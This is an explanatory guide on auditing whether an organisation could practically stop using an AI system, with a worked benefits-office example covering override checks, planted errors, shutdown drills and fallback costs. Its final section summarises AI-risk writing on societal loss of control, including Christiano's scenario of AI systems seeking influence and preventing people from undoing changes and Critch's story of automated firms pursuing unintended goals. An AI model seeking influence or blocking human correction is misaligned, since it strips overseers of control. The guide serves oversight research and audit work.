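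Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because people can justify it afterwards as the best possible. The managers who run the system should therefore not set the standards alone.

### 2. Find out who may stop the system

The reviewer asks for the names of the people who may pause or stop the system, and for the document that gives them this authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes "stop-the-line" authority, which means that staff who suspect a fault affecting many cases should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The checklist is for EU institutions to assess themselves, and the EDPS says it is not a formal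 test of compliance.

A chart shows only who has formal authority to stop the system, so the reviewer also tries to reach that person. A caseworker might notice a run of odd drafts at six on a Friday evening. If only the director can stop the system, and she is on leave with no deputy, the office will keep signing about 600 drafts every working day until she returns. The reviewer can time a practice call without anyone stopping the system, and ask whoever answers what they would do next and whose approval they would need.

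A reviewer should also check whether committees have the power to change how a system is used. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

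This problem is easier to fix before an organization buys a system. Brown and Yamoah propose that hospitals ask, when buying a product, whether a patient or clinician can stop an output from taking effect until a person has reviewed it. They would have hospitals reject any product that doesn't allow this, however accurate it is.

### 3. Read the contract

The contract shows what leaving would cost and how long the supplier can take over its part. Four kinds of term matter most:

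- Notice. The reviewer needs both the notice the customer must give to leave and the notice the supplier must give before it withdraws or changes the model.
- Data. The contract should specify which records the supplier returns, in what format and by when. Caseworkers' corrections and notes are as important as the original files.
- Payments. These include cancellation fees and any minimum spending for the rest of the term.
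- Help with leaving, such as a right to keep the old system running while the office moves to another.

Suppose the office pays £50,000 a month and must keep paying for the 14 months left on its contract. Leaving today would cost £700,000. If the director can approve only £250,000 on her own authority, she cannot refuse the supplier without the ministry's approval, even if her job description gives her the power to stop the system.

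A reviewer can easily check some contract terms. To test a right to data return, the reviewer can ask the supplier for 100 complete case files now and try to open them in another program. If the corrections are missing or the attachments will not open, the right is worth much less than it appears. No clause helps if the supplier goes bankrupt or a government orders it to withdraw the model overnight. For AI that an organisation cannot do without, NIST's *Manage* recommends checking the contingency plans for third-party systems separately. *Manage* is part of the playbook for the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidelines that the US standards institute is now revising.

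### 4. Map everything that uses the system

A dependency map lists every program, team and outside body that sends work to the AI system or uses what it produces. NIST advises organisations to consider these upstream and downstream effects before they take a system out of service, temporarily or permanently. In STPA, the safety-engineering method that Barrett and colleagues apply to AI, analysts identify the losses they want to prevent before they draw the system. A reviewer can do the same by starting with a loss, such as a claimant not getting paid, and working backwards.

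Access logs show which accounts have called the system. They should cover at least a year, because a job such as the annual change in benefit rates may appear only once. Invoices can reveal AI features inside other software, and interviews can reveal uses that nobody approved. For each use, the reviewer records what would happen after an hour, a day and a week without the system.

Suppose the map shows that the office's payment program rejects any claim without a case summary, which the AI system writes. Caseworkers could decide 300 claims a week by hand, but the office could not pay any of them. The office could change the program to let caseworkers type the summary themselves. If typing it took half an hour, each claim would take two and a half hours instead of two, and the 15 caseworkers could complete 240 claims a week.

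The map should also include the fallback. The caseworkers' search tool for benefit law might run on the same model as the drafting system, so both would fail together, just when the caseworkers most needed the search tool. Two departments might also be relying on the same ten agency workers as their fallback.

### 5. Count the staff and calculate the coverage ratio

The coverage ratio compares what the fallback can do with what it has to do:

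> Coverage ratio = work the fallback can do within the deadline ÷ minimum acceptable service

Both figures must cover the same period. If the office has fixed its payment program so that summaries take no extra time, its caseworkers can decide 300 of the week's 1,000 urgent claims, a ratio of 0.3. A ratio below 1 means refusal is impractical under those conditions. Here, 700 urgent claims would go undecided in the first week.

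A later deadline raises the ratio if the office uses the time to recruit. The table assumes the office can train 15 caseworkers every four weeks and keeps using AI until the deadline.

| Deadline | Caseworkers | Decisions a week without AI | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 15 | 300 | 0.3 |
| 4 weeks | 30 | 600 | 0.6 |
| 8 weeks | 45 | 900 | 0.9 |
| 12 weeks | 60 | 1,200 | 1.2 |

The ratio does not include cost. To reach 1, the office needs 35 more caseworkers at a cost of £1.4 million a year, and the ministry still has to decide whether it can afford them.

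These figures also assume that everyone can still decide 20 claims a week. The reviewer should ask who has decided a claim unaided in the past year and check the answer against the files. A job title or an old training certificate is weak evidence. If only six of the 15 have done so, the office has recent evidence for 120 decisions a week, or a ratio of 0.12. The reviewer should then report a range of 0.12 to 0.3. The EDPS checklist includes regular tests of how well staff decide without the automated system, and an organisation that ran them could replace the assumed 20 with a measured figure.

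An average ratio can hide a staff shortage in one task. If the office has twice the staff it needs for housing claims and half the staff it needs for disability claims, the two ratios average 1.25, but disability claimants still go without decisions. Unless staff can move between tasks, the reviewer should calculate the ratio separately for each essential task. The reviewer should also calculate it for both the busiest week and an ordinary one.

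The ratio also does not measure harm. The hospital's six radiologists can read 240 of its 300 urgent scans a day, a ratio of 0.8. The benefits office's ratio is much lower, but the 60 patients whose scans go unread may suffer more than 700 claimants who wait another week.

### 6. Follow overrides to the end

A count of overrides is ambiguous, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends also checking the reasons for rejections and how long staff spend on reviews, and reading individual cases. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but have little effect. It suggests finding out whether the people who check outputs could change outcomes.

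The reviewer could take 20 overrides and trace each one through to the letter the claimant received. If a manager restored the AI draft in 12 of them, the caseworkers' authority is weaker than the log suggests. The reviewer could also check whether staff can override any output or only those in a predefined list of exceptions, a question from the EU AI Act checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026).

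The sample must include cases where staff agreed with the system, and both favourable and unfavourable decisions. When the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) examined automated recruitment, most employers thought that their managers made the decisions. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. A reviewer who sampled only successful applicants would have seen careful human judgement and missed this problem.

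A reviewer can next look at the people who made the overrides. The ICO took the view in 2019 that staff who check an AI system must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding it, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

The reviewer can look for penalties by comparing the appraisals, bonuses, shifts and departures of staff who often override the AI with those of similar colleagues. Suppose that in an organisation of 200 people, 10 of the 50 who overrode most often got a poor appraisal (20%), compared with 12 of the other 150 (8%). Carelessness, rather than a penalty, might explain the difference, since careless staff may also override carelessly. The reviewer should look separately at overrides that later proved correct. If the staff who made those also got worse appraisals, carelessness is a less likely explanation.

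With only 15 caseworkers, such percentages would mean little, so the reviewer would have to read the personnel files and talk in confidence with current and former staff. A clean record is also uninformative if nobody has overridden the AI, because managers have not yet had to react to an override.

Some targets penalize workers for overriding an AI, even though no one intended them to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists among its design principles that overriding should not hurt a worker's career when performance is measured by throughput. In the benefits office, a caseworker who rejects five drafts in a week and decides those claims herself closes 150 files instead of 200. If her bonus depends on closing 200, she loses it because she corrected mistakes in the drafts.

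### 7. Try the non-AI channel

If members of the public may ask for a person to decide, the reviewer should have testers make that request by telephone, through the website and at the front desk. The testers can note whether staff know about the option, how long a decision takes, and whether the person deciding starts from the AI draft. Ten or twenty requests are enough to expose a channel that barely works, and the office can add staff time to handle them so that no real claimant waits longer.

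ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that a review by a person should involve a trained reviewer who has all the relevant data, considers any new evidence and has authority to change the decision. The organisation must respond to a request within a month, which it can extend by two months for complex requests. Spot checks it carries out on its own initiative do not count. This is draft guidance on decisions that a computer makes alone, and it will inform a statutory code of practice, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

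An office could meet the one-month limit and still fail the terms of the review. If AI-drafted decisions take two weeks and the non-AI channel takes four, a claimant with no money for food cannot wait the extra two weeks. The quality of decisions may also differ, so an experienced caseworker should decide a sample of claims from both channels again, without knowing which channel each came from.

A low number of requests doesn't prove that the public is content, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends testing whether people can find and use the procedure, and checking that someone other than the original decision-maker reviews the case.

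### 8. Plant known errors

A reviewer can plant known mistakes among real drafts to test whether staff can refuse a single output in practice. These seeded errors also give some idea of whether staff would notice that the whole system had gone wrong.

Interviews are a poor substitute for these sources because people can misjudge the systems they work with. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* describes British research in which London police officers greatly overestimated the reliability of live facial recognition.

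The reviewer starts with closed claims for which two experienced caseworkers have independently agreed on the right answer. Each claim gets a correct draft and a copy with one mistake, such as an income counted twice or a missed disability payment. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) similarly tests the judgement of AI systems by pairing a verified reference with a version that has one known change. Some mistakes should cause a wrongful refusal and others a wrongful grant. No caseworker should see both versions of the same claim.

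Suppose the office plants 40 wrong drafts and its caseworkers reject six of them, or 15%. A different 40 might have given a different result. Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

- (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.15, n is 40 and z is 1.96, so the interval runs from about 7% to 29%. With 400 planted drafts and the same 15%, it would narrow to between 12% and 19%. Forty drafts are too few to measure the rate precisely, but they show that these caseworkers miss most errors of this kind. The formula treats the 40 results as independent, so if one caseworker caught all six errors, the uncertainty about the whole office is greater than the interval suggests.

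The office also plants 40 correct drafts, because a caseworker who rejected everything would catch every error.

| Who checks the drafts | Wrong drafts rejected | Correct drafts rejected | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office's caseworkers | 6 of 40 | 0 of 40 | They recognise some errors but miss most |
| Staff who reject at random | 6 of 40 | 6 of 40 | They cannot tell wrong drafts from correct ones |
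| Staff who reject everything | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | They distrust the system or want to pass the test |
| Careful staff | 36 of 40 | 1 of 40 | They can refuse individual outputs |

This result helps to interpret the override log. Suppose the log shows 30 overrides a week, all of them justified. If caseworkers catch 15% of wrong drafts, there must be about 200 wrong drafts a week, and about 170 get through. The ends of the interval give a range of about 100 to 425 wrong drafts a week. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, so the reviewer should model them on mistakes the system has made.

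A low rate can have several causes, and the office could run two more rounds to tell them apart, much as the study of AI judgement compared a neutral condition with one that explicitly asked for an audit. In the first, caseworkers would know that some drafts are wrong. In the second, they would also have an hour for each file. If the rate jumps as soon as they know about the errors, that suggests they had not been looking hard. If it rises only with the extra hour, they were short of time. If it stays low in both rounds, they may have lost the skill to judge a claim.

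Planted errors could hurt real people if one escaped into the payment system. The EDPS checklist allows such exercises only where they do not affect individuals or impair the work of the staff. For the office, this means several precautions:

- Planted files use invented names, and the payment and letter programs block their reference numbers.
- Someone outside the team keeps a list of the planted files and confirms afterwards that all of them are gone.
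- The office leaves the files out of its statistics and out of any data used to train the AI system.
- Caseworkers know that tests take place, though not when, and managers do not use individual results for discipline.
- The office adds staff time, so that real claims do not wait. Checking 80 planted drafts takes 16 hours at 12 minutes each, and a coordinator tells any caseworker who rejects one to stop before she spends two hours deciding it.

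The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, suggests a related "mystery shopping" exercise that uses deliberately misleading information to check that human input is meaningful.

Published experiments cannot replace a local test. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. Green and Chen (2019) gave people criminal case files with or without an algorithm's risk score and asked for a pretrial decision. According to the summary in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the score did not make decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in decisions. The office can use the same design by giving the same closed claims to some caseworkers with a draft and to others without one. But it shouldn't assume that its caseworkers, with their own training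 and deadlines, would produce the same result.

### What paper evidence misses

Records list obstacles separately, but a withdrawal would bring them all at once. The six caseworkers with recent experience would have to decide urgent claims, train recruits and answer calls from worried claimants in the same week. If the training and calls took half their time, the ratio based on recent evidence would fall from 0.12 to 0.06. A reviewer also cannot tell from staff files how many caseworkers would resign or fall ill after a month of working by hand, and the dependency map will omit any use that was missing from the logs and that staff did not mention.

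The evidence also goes out of date, for example when the supplier changes the model or two of the six experienced caseworkers leave. Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often to repeat tests of human oversight, and that good tests need time and expertise that small organisations may lack. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test where the checklist results are unclear.

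The desk review is enough for the benefits office. Even the most favourable reading of its records gives a coverage ratio of 0.3, so the ministry does not need to stop the system to learn that it could not manage without it. If the office had 60 caseworkers and a ratio of 1.2, the records could not show whether it could manage, because the ratio would fall below 1 if each caseworker handled 16 claims a week instead of 20.

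## How can a reviewer test refusal by switching the system off?

Suppose the ministry responds to the desk review by listing a reserve of 45 former caseworkers who now do other jobs in the ministry and would return to the benefits office in an emergency. Together with the 15 current caseworkers, they could decide 1,200 claims a week at the usual 20 each. The minimum is 1,000, so the coverage ratio rises to 1.2 at almost no cost. But nobody can tell from the records whether these people would turn up, remember the work and stay long enough.

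A reviewer can check whether an organisation could refuse an AI system in practice by running a withdrawal test, in which the organisation switches the system off for a planned period and relies on its fallback to do the work. Hospitals, banks and software companies already rehearse the loss of systems they depend on, and pilots practise flying without automation. Nobody appears to have published the results of a withdrawal test on an AI system, so these fields offer the best evidence on how to run one.

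### Test the supplier and the AI separately

The office needs one test in which it switches to another AI supplier and a second in which it works without AI, because a spare supplier would not help its caseworkers decide claims by hand.

In *Business continuity and exit plans*, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the UK's banks and insurers, expects firms to prepare for a "stressed exit", such as one that follows a supplier's collapse. It wants them to define success in advance by measures such as cost and time, and to test the plan as far as possible. The PRA lists a return to in-house work and a move to a backup supplier as possible exits, but has no preferred form of exit. A bank could therefore rehearse only a change of supplier, as it could under the EU's exit rules.

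The PRA reviewed insurers' contingency plans in 2019, and the good practice it found is relevant to the ministry's reserve. An insurer that planned to bring work back in-house was supposed to consider whether it would need more staff and where they would sit, and to show that it had tested its main assumptions. The review looked at plans, so it doesn't show that the exits would have worked.

### Prepare before switching anything off

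The office first has caseworkers decide closed claims in a copy of the case-management program with the AI switched off. This puts no claimant at risk and should expose practical obstacles, such as a payment program that rejects any claim without an AI-written summary.

Preparing for a shutdown test may do more good than the test itself. *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* (Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ulm University Hospital in Germany rehearsed a complete computer failure. Staff spent eight months finding work that depended on computers and writing paper procedures for it. The share of units with a written plan for such a failure rose from 1.7% to 86.7%, and Pfenninger and colleagues thought this preparation helped more than the exercise. They still expected departments' output to fall to between a quarter and a third of normal. The blood bank scored best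 for resilience because it had always worked mainly on paper.

The office then tests one team on real claims. The team has three current caseworkers and nine people from the reserve, and it takes a fifth of the office's work, or 600 claims a week. About 200 of these are urgent, so the team's minimum is 200 decisions a week, with at most 5% wrong.

Real withdrawals can hurt people. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review of research on electronic records, cites a study in which patients exposed to a records outage spent 10% longer in the operating room. The office therefore sets its stop conditions before it begins:

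- Three more trained people stand by with the AI system. At 200 claims a week each, they could take over all the team's work.
- They decide any urgent claim that the team has not reached by the end of the next working day. The reviewer still counts it as part of the team's backlog.
- The test ends if the team falls a full day behind on urgent claims, which is 40 claims, or if more than 10% of its decisions are wrong.
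- Someone who does not answer to the office's director can end the test at any time.

The office also has to check that it can switch the system back on. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test in which engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find out what relied on it. Within minutes, staff and customers lost access to important systems. The engineers called off the test, but their method of reversing it failed because they had never tried it. They needed up to an hour to restore access another way. Google now requires engineers to test the reversal before any test on that scale. Meta tracks dependencies among its systems to make sure none would block recovery from an outage.

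### How much notice, and how long?

A reviewer should announce the first test so that staff can learn the procedures. Even an announced test can find hidden dependencies. *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my* (Ross and Rensin, 2017) describes some Google servers that were meant only for testing but had become critical to other teams' services. Once a quarter, the servers' owners now warn everyone and then block almost all use for several hours, which gives them a list of the services that should not have been relying on the servers.

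A later test should be a surprise to the team, but the standby staff and the person who can stop the test must know the date. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a US government safety guide for hospitals, recommends an unannounced drill at least once a year for the loss of electronic records. It adds that many organisations are likely to have employees who do not know how to work on paper.

Staff sometimes pass surprise tests. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) describes drills in which actors pretending to have symptoms of flu or measles visited 41 New York health centres. In 49 of 50 drills, staff gave the actor a mask or alerted the medical team. But this task was short and familiar, and a caseworker would find it much harder to decide claims by hand for a month.

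The test must last long enough for slow problems to appear. The Ulm exercise compressed 72 simulated hours into three, so it could reveal missing forms but not staff fatigue. Under the US guide, hospitals should keep enough paper forms for at least eight hours, but a fifth of the hospitals in a 2016 government survey had experienced longer outages, according to HIPAA Journal. The benefits office promises a decision within two weeks, so even with a growing queue, few decisions would be late until the third week. The office should plan a test of at least four weeks.

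### What to measure

The reviewer needs seven measurements:

- Time to stop, from the first report of a fault to the last AI draft. It includes the time staff spend working out what has gone wrong. When an intensive-care records system failed in London, patchy network problems delayed the diagnosis, as Lalmahomed, West and colleagues (2019) report in *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care*.
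- The share of the minimum acceptable service that the team keeps up.
- The error rate, from a blind second decision on a sample of claims.
- The backlog, with urgent claims counted separately.
- Staff strain, from absences, overtime and a daily rating of workload.
- Hidden use of other AI tools, from network logs and a confidential survey.
- Time to recover, which ends when the extra backlog has gone, not when the system restarts.

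A reviewer needs to measure strain on staff separately, because staff can protect the service by working harder. In 2017 a failed software update left three Swedish emergency departments without electronic records for a total of 96 hours. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms were already studying workload there, and they reported the effects in *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (2019). At the smallest hospital, in Motala, patients stayed no longer than usual, but the share of staff ratings showing a high workload rose from 23% to 41%.

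The largest hospital, in Linköping, brought in a complete extra team and tracked patients on a spreadsheet, and the median stay rose by only 19 minutes. Norrköping had one extra doctor during the day and nothing to replace the electronic list of patients. Its median stay rose by 76 minutes, and the number of patients per bed more than doubled. Wretborn and colleagues suspect that the extra staff and simple substitutes explain the difference, though three hospitals are too few to prove it. Norrköping was also too stretched to collect workload ratings, so a reviewer should treat missing data as a warning.

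### Reading the results

Here are invented results for the team's two tests. The backlog includes claims that the standby staff decided.

| | Limit | Another supplier, week 2 | No AI, day 1 | No AI, week 1 | No AI, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People deciding claims | None | 3 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Claims decided | At least 200 a week (40 a day) | 570 | 44 | 210 | 160 |
| Share of minimum service | At least 100% | 285% | 110% | 105% | 80% |
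| Wrong decisions | At most 5% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Urgent backlog at the end | Under 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Total backlog at the end | None | 180 | 76 | 390 | 830 |
| Staff reporting a high workload | None | 1 of 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 9 |
| Decisions made with other AI tools | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 18 |

The team would have passed a one-day test without AI. It also seems to pass the first week, but caseworkers used a public chatbot for 20 of the 210 claims. If each of those took half an hour, the same ten hours of work without the chatbot would have produced only five decisions, bringing the total to 195, just below the minimum. The caseworkers may also have sent claimants' private details to a company that had no right to them.

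On the second Monday, three members of the reserve went back to their own departments, whose work had been piling up. The other nine people each decided about 18 claims that week, the same as before, so the departures explain most of the fall in output. The error rate doubled, perhaps because the people who stayed were rushing. By Friday the team was 40 urgent claims behind, and the test ended two weeks early.

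The move to another supplier went well. The spare system took two days to connect, and by the second week three caseworkers were deciding nearly three times the minimum number of cases. A manager who reported only this test could truthfully say the office can leave its supplier, but would be leaving out that it cannot work without AI for two weeks.

Recovery would also be slow. If the whole office had switched the system off for two weeks with the same results, 4,150 claims would be waiting. Even with the system back on, the 15 caseworkers would need all their time for the 3,000 new claims that arrive each week, so five people from the reserve would have to stay another four weeks to clear the queue.

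Staff also have to reconcile the records. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology* (2026), a study of Austrian laboratories, warns that workarounds during an outage make mistakes more likely and harder to detect, because the usual electronic checks are off. The office should therefore check whether any claims were decided by two people or by nobody.

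Test results go out of date. The office could repeat the full test once a year and run a shorter one whenever a tenth of the people who operate the fallback have changed.

### How tests mislead

Advance notice makes a shutdown test look more successful than it otherwise would, because a team that knows the date can clear its queue and cancel leave. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a planned outage at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. The hospital told every department in advance and scheduled the outage for 2:00 to 3:30 in the morning, when doctors issued only 22 prescriptions. This was a sensible way to protect patients during an upgrade, but it can't be used to predict how the hospital would cope with an outage at noon.

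Borrowing staff for the test is a problem when a real withdrawal would need more of them. The ministry's other departments released nine people for the test, and three left after a week, but a real withdrawal would need all 45 at once. The reviewer should ask each department to confirm in writing how many people it could release at the same time, and for how long.

The test result also depends on the season. If urgent claims rise by 30% in January, the office's minimum rises from 1,000 to 1,300 claims a week, and a team that barely passed in June would fail. The reviewer can test in the busy season or, if that is too dangerous, raise the pass mark in the quiet one.

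Exemptions can hide the worst cases of dependence. Google's quarterly outage exempts a small list of services. If the benefits office exempted disability claims because only one caseworker could decide them by hand, the test would miss the most important finding.

Managers may also avoid a test they expect to fail. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found in *Hospitals Largely Reported Addressing Requirements for EHR Contingency Plans* that almost all hospitals had written plans for losing their electronic records. But Healthcare Finance News reports that 73% had procedures for testing and revising their plans, and only 45% of those, or about a third of all hospitals, trained staff through the recommended drills. Over half of hospitals had an unplanned outage, and about a quarter of those had delays in patient care.

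One hospital said it avoided drills because an unnecessary shutdown would endanger patients. An outsider can't easily tell whether this is a good reason or an excuse. A hospital worried about patients can still rehearse on a simulated copy of the system, so a manager who refuses that as well probably has another motive. Someone outside the office should choose the test dates and record every test that managers postpone or cancel, with their reasons. Until the test takes place, the reviewer should report the office's ability to refuse as unknown.

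### Remedies and their price

The office failed mainly because people went back to their other jobs, and the cheapest remedy for that is to make the reserve more dependable. Departments could agree in writing to release their people for up to 12 weeks, and each person could spend two days a month deciding claims by hand. Those two days a month add up to 1,080 working days a year for 45 people, or about £200,000 in salaries.

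| Remedy | Price | What it makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| A dependable reserve | About £200,000 a year | Working without AI for up to 12 weeks |
| Retained staff: 35 more caseworkers | £1.4 million a year | Working without AI indefinitely |
| AI-free practice: one day in five for current staff | £160,000 a year | Keeping the skill to decide claims |
| A second supplier, with regular tests and approvals | Perhaps £100,000 a year | Leaving one supplier |
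| Slower rollout: keeping one of the closed offices open for another year | £1.8 million, once | Finding faults before the fallback has gone |

The cost of retaining staff depends on how fast they work. If each caseworker decides 16 claims a week, about what the team managed without the chatbot, the office needs 63 caseworkers in total instead of 50, and the extra staff cost £1.92 million a year. Permanent caseworkers who decide claims by hand every week would probably be faster than people who returned after years away.

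Practice preserves skill only if people practise the right things. In 2009 an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic after its automation received faulty speed readings and handed control to the crew. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, the accident report listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the causes, and airline guidelines now recommend regular manual flying. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) reports that the US regulator also expects pilots to keep checking whether automated outputs are reasonable.

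Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could mostly still handle the aircraft, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing failed instruments. The sample is small, but the result suggests that caseworkers should practise judging eligibility rather than typing decision letters. The amount of practice also matters, since people under the simulated 20% rule still lost most of their skill.

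A slower rollout works only if the ministry uses the extra time to test. It could have run the test without AI before it closed the first of the two other offices, and kept that office open if the test failed. Waiting a year without testing would have cost the ministry £1.8 million, and it would have learned little.

### When is it worth paying?

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until you know more. The ministry would use its fallback only if it learned something bad, such as that a court had banned AI-drafted decisions. The fallback's value in a given year is therefore roughly the chance of such news multiplied by the loss the fallback would prevent.

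Suppose the office has no reserve, must stop using AI at once and can train 15 new caseworkers every four weeks. It falls short by 700 urgent claims a week for the first four weeks, 400 for the next four and 100 for the four after that, a total of 4,800 claims. If each causes £2,000 of harm through hunger, emergency loans and appeals, the loss is £9.6 million.

Retaining 35 caseworkers would prevent that loss for £1.4 million a year. If the chance of having to stop is 25% a year, the fallback is worth £2.4 million and the ministry should pay for it. At 5% it is worth only £480,000, which does not justify the cost. The break-even chance is just under 15% a year, or about once in seven years. The dependable reserve costs much less, so if a second test showed that it worked, it would be worth having at a chance of just over 2%.

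The ministry must stop using the system if it is banned, but may be able to keep using it if it is faulty. Suppose the system turns out to be biased, and using it for another 12 weeks while new caseworkers train would cause £3 million of harm. Without a fallback, the ministry would do better to keep the system running than to lose £9.6 million by stopping. The fallback would therefore prevent at most £3 million of harm. If the chance of such a fault is 25%, the fallback is worth £750,000, which would justify the cost of the reserve but not of the retained staff.

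All these calculations depend on a probability that nobody knows well. The removal of Claude from the Pentagon is some evidence of how often an organisation might lose a supplier, but not of how often it might have to give up AI. The ministry also has a reason to underestimate the probability, because claimants would bear most of the harm. It could publish its estimate and revise it each year. Faults in a new system have had little time to appear, so the chance of having to give it up is probably highest at the start, when a fallback is also easiest to keep. If the system ran for several years without a serious fault, the ministry could let the reserve shrink as people retired.

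## Could a whole society lose the practical ability to refuse AI?

The benefits office could regain the ability to refuse AI by hiring 135 caseworkers from elsewhere. But if a hundred such offices stopped using AI in the same week, they would need 13,500, and none would have any to spare. Some researchers think a whole society could end up like this, with a legal right to stop using AI that no government could exercise in practice.

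As with a single office, the answer depends on how much AI must be given up and how soon. A country that bans one chatbot gives up very little. The disputed claim is that a state could become unable to give up AI across most of its economy or its armed forces, even if it had several years to do so.

### The argument step by step

1. AI systems do a growing share of the work in companies, government and the armed forces.
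2. Companies and states that refuse AI lose to those that use it.
3. The people, skills and organisations that could do the work without AI disappear.
4. Stopping AI would then threaten people's livelihoods or the country's security.
5. The right to stop therefore remains, but nobody can use it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a whole society could lose the practical ability to refuse AI. Its short passage on the "erosion of control" begins with what it calls self-reinforcing dependence. Once AI sets the pace of business, companies need more AI just to keep up, so they move from automating emails to automating departments and supply chains.

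A society reaches irreversible entanglement when essential infrastructure and markets would risk collapse without AI, and people have lost the skills to take back control. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense damage. In their last stage, the cession of authority, governments keep automated defence systems because an army without them would lose. Throughout, people give up power through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money, without any AI system seizing it.

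*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives more reasons to expect human alternatives to AI to disappear. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a new employee may need years of training. Employing people also involves taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. And people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take over, which the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment, so a profession can shrink before AI is able to replace it.

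Both works rely mainly on reasoning about incentives, and some steps in that reasoning are weaker than others. The claim that those who refuse AI lose to those who use it fits companies and armies well. But the benefits office had no competitors and still lost its fallback, because the ministry wanted to save money. Competition can speed up dependence, but other pressures can cause it too.

Losing human alternatives is the easiest step to prevent. Airlines would struggle if they refused automation, but regulators require them to employ pilots who can fly without it. A society could similarly use AI for almost everything and still pay some people to stay in practice at doing the work themselves.

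*Superintelligence Strategy* also gives advice that could bring entanglement closer. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrate AI into military command, because they expect national strength to depend on it. They recognise that keeping meaningful human control over such systems is hard and has no purely technical solution. But a state that followed their advice would have more to lose if it later stopped using AI in these ways.

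### Earlier versions

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar process in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected AI to be much better at pursuing goals people can measure than the ones they care about. A police force might use it to lower the number of reported crimes without preventing crime. People would notice that something was wrong, and some states might "really put on the brakes", but those states would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano added that a large effort to reduce dependence on unreliable machines might be very expensive.

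In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano said people might eventually be unable to undo such changes because they would have no other options and because the AI systems could stop them. Only the lack of options is dependence. The second half of his 2019 post is largely about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, so evidence for or against that behaviour does not settle whether a society could become dependent on obedient systems.

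Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, told a story about automated production in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies adopt software that does the work of managers, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies start to trade mainly with each other and, within a few years, replace nearly all their workers. They sell people plenty of cheap goods. In one version, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or watch their economies fall behind. When some people ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and "the people depending on them to survive".

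Critch argued that the outcome would be much the same whichever jobs or companies were automated first. He compared the process to a group that keeps walking to a restaurant even if one member wanders off. He thought shutting down a single company would achieve little because others would take its place, and that reducing the competitive pressure on all of them might be more effective.

Critch's story ends with human extinction because the automated companies pursue objectives that nobody intended. Competition alone does not explain that ending, since a fully automated company that served its shareholders faithfully could be just as efficient as any other, and its owners could spend the profits on whatever they liked. Dependence matters in the story because it prevents people from correcting the companies' objectives once they discover the problem.

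### How competition removes a fallback

Suppose two insurers use AI to handle claims. Each could also pay £3 million a year to keep reserve staff who can do the work without AI. The table gives each firm's annual profit in millions of pounds.

| | Rival keeps its reserve | Rival drops its reserve |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps its reserve** | Firm 10, rival 10 | Firm 5, rival 13 |
| **Firm drops its reserve** | Firm 13, rival 5 | Firm 8, rival 8 |

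A firm that drops its reserve alone can cut prices and win customers. If both firms drop their reserves, neither wins customers from the other, lower prices use up the £3 million saving, and occasional AI failures cost each firm an average of £2 million a year.

Each firm earns £3 million more by dropping its reserve, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it, and each ends up £2 million worse off than if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither manager is careless or wrong about AI.

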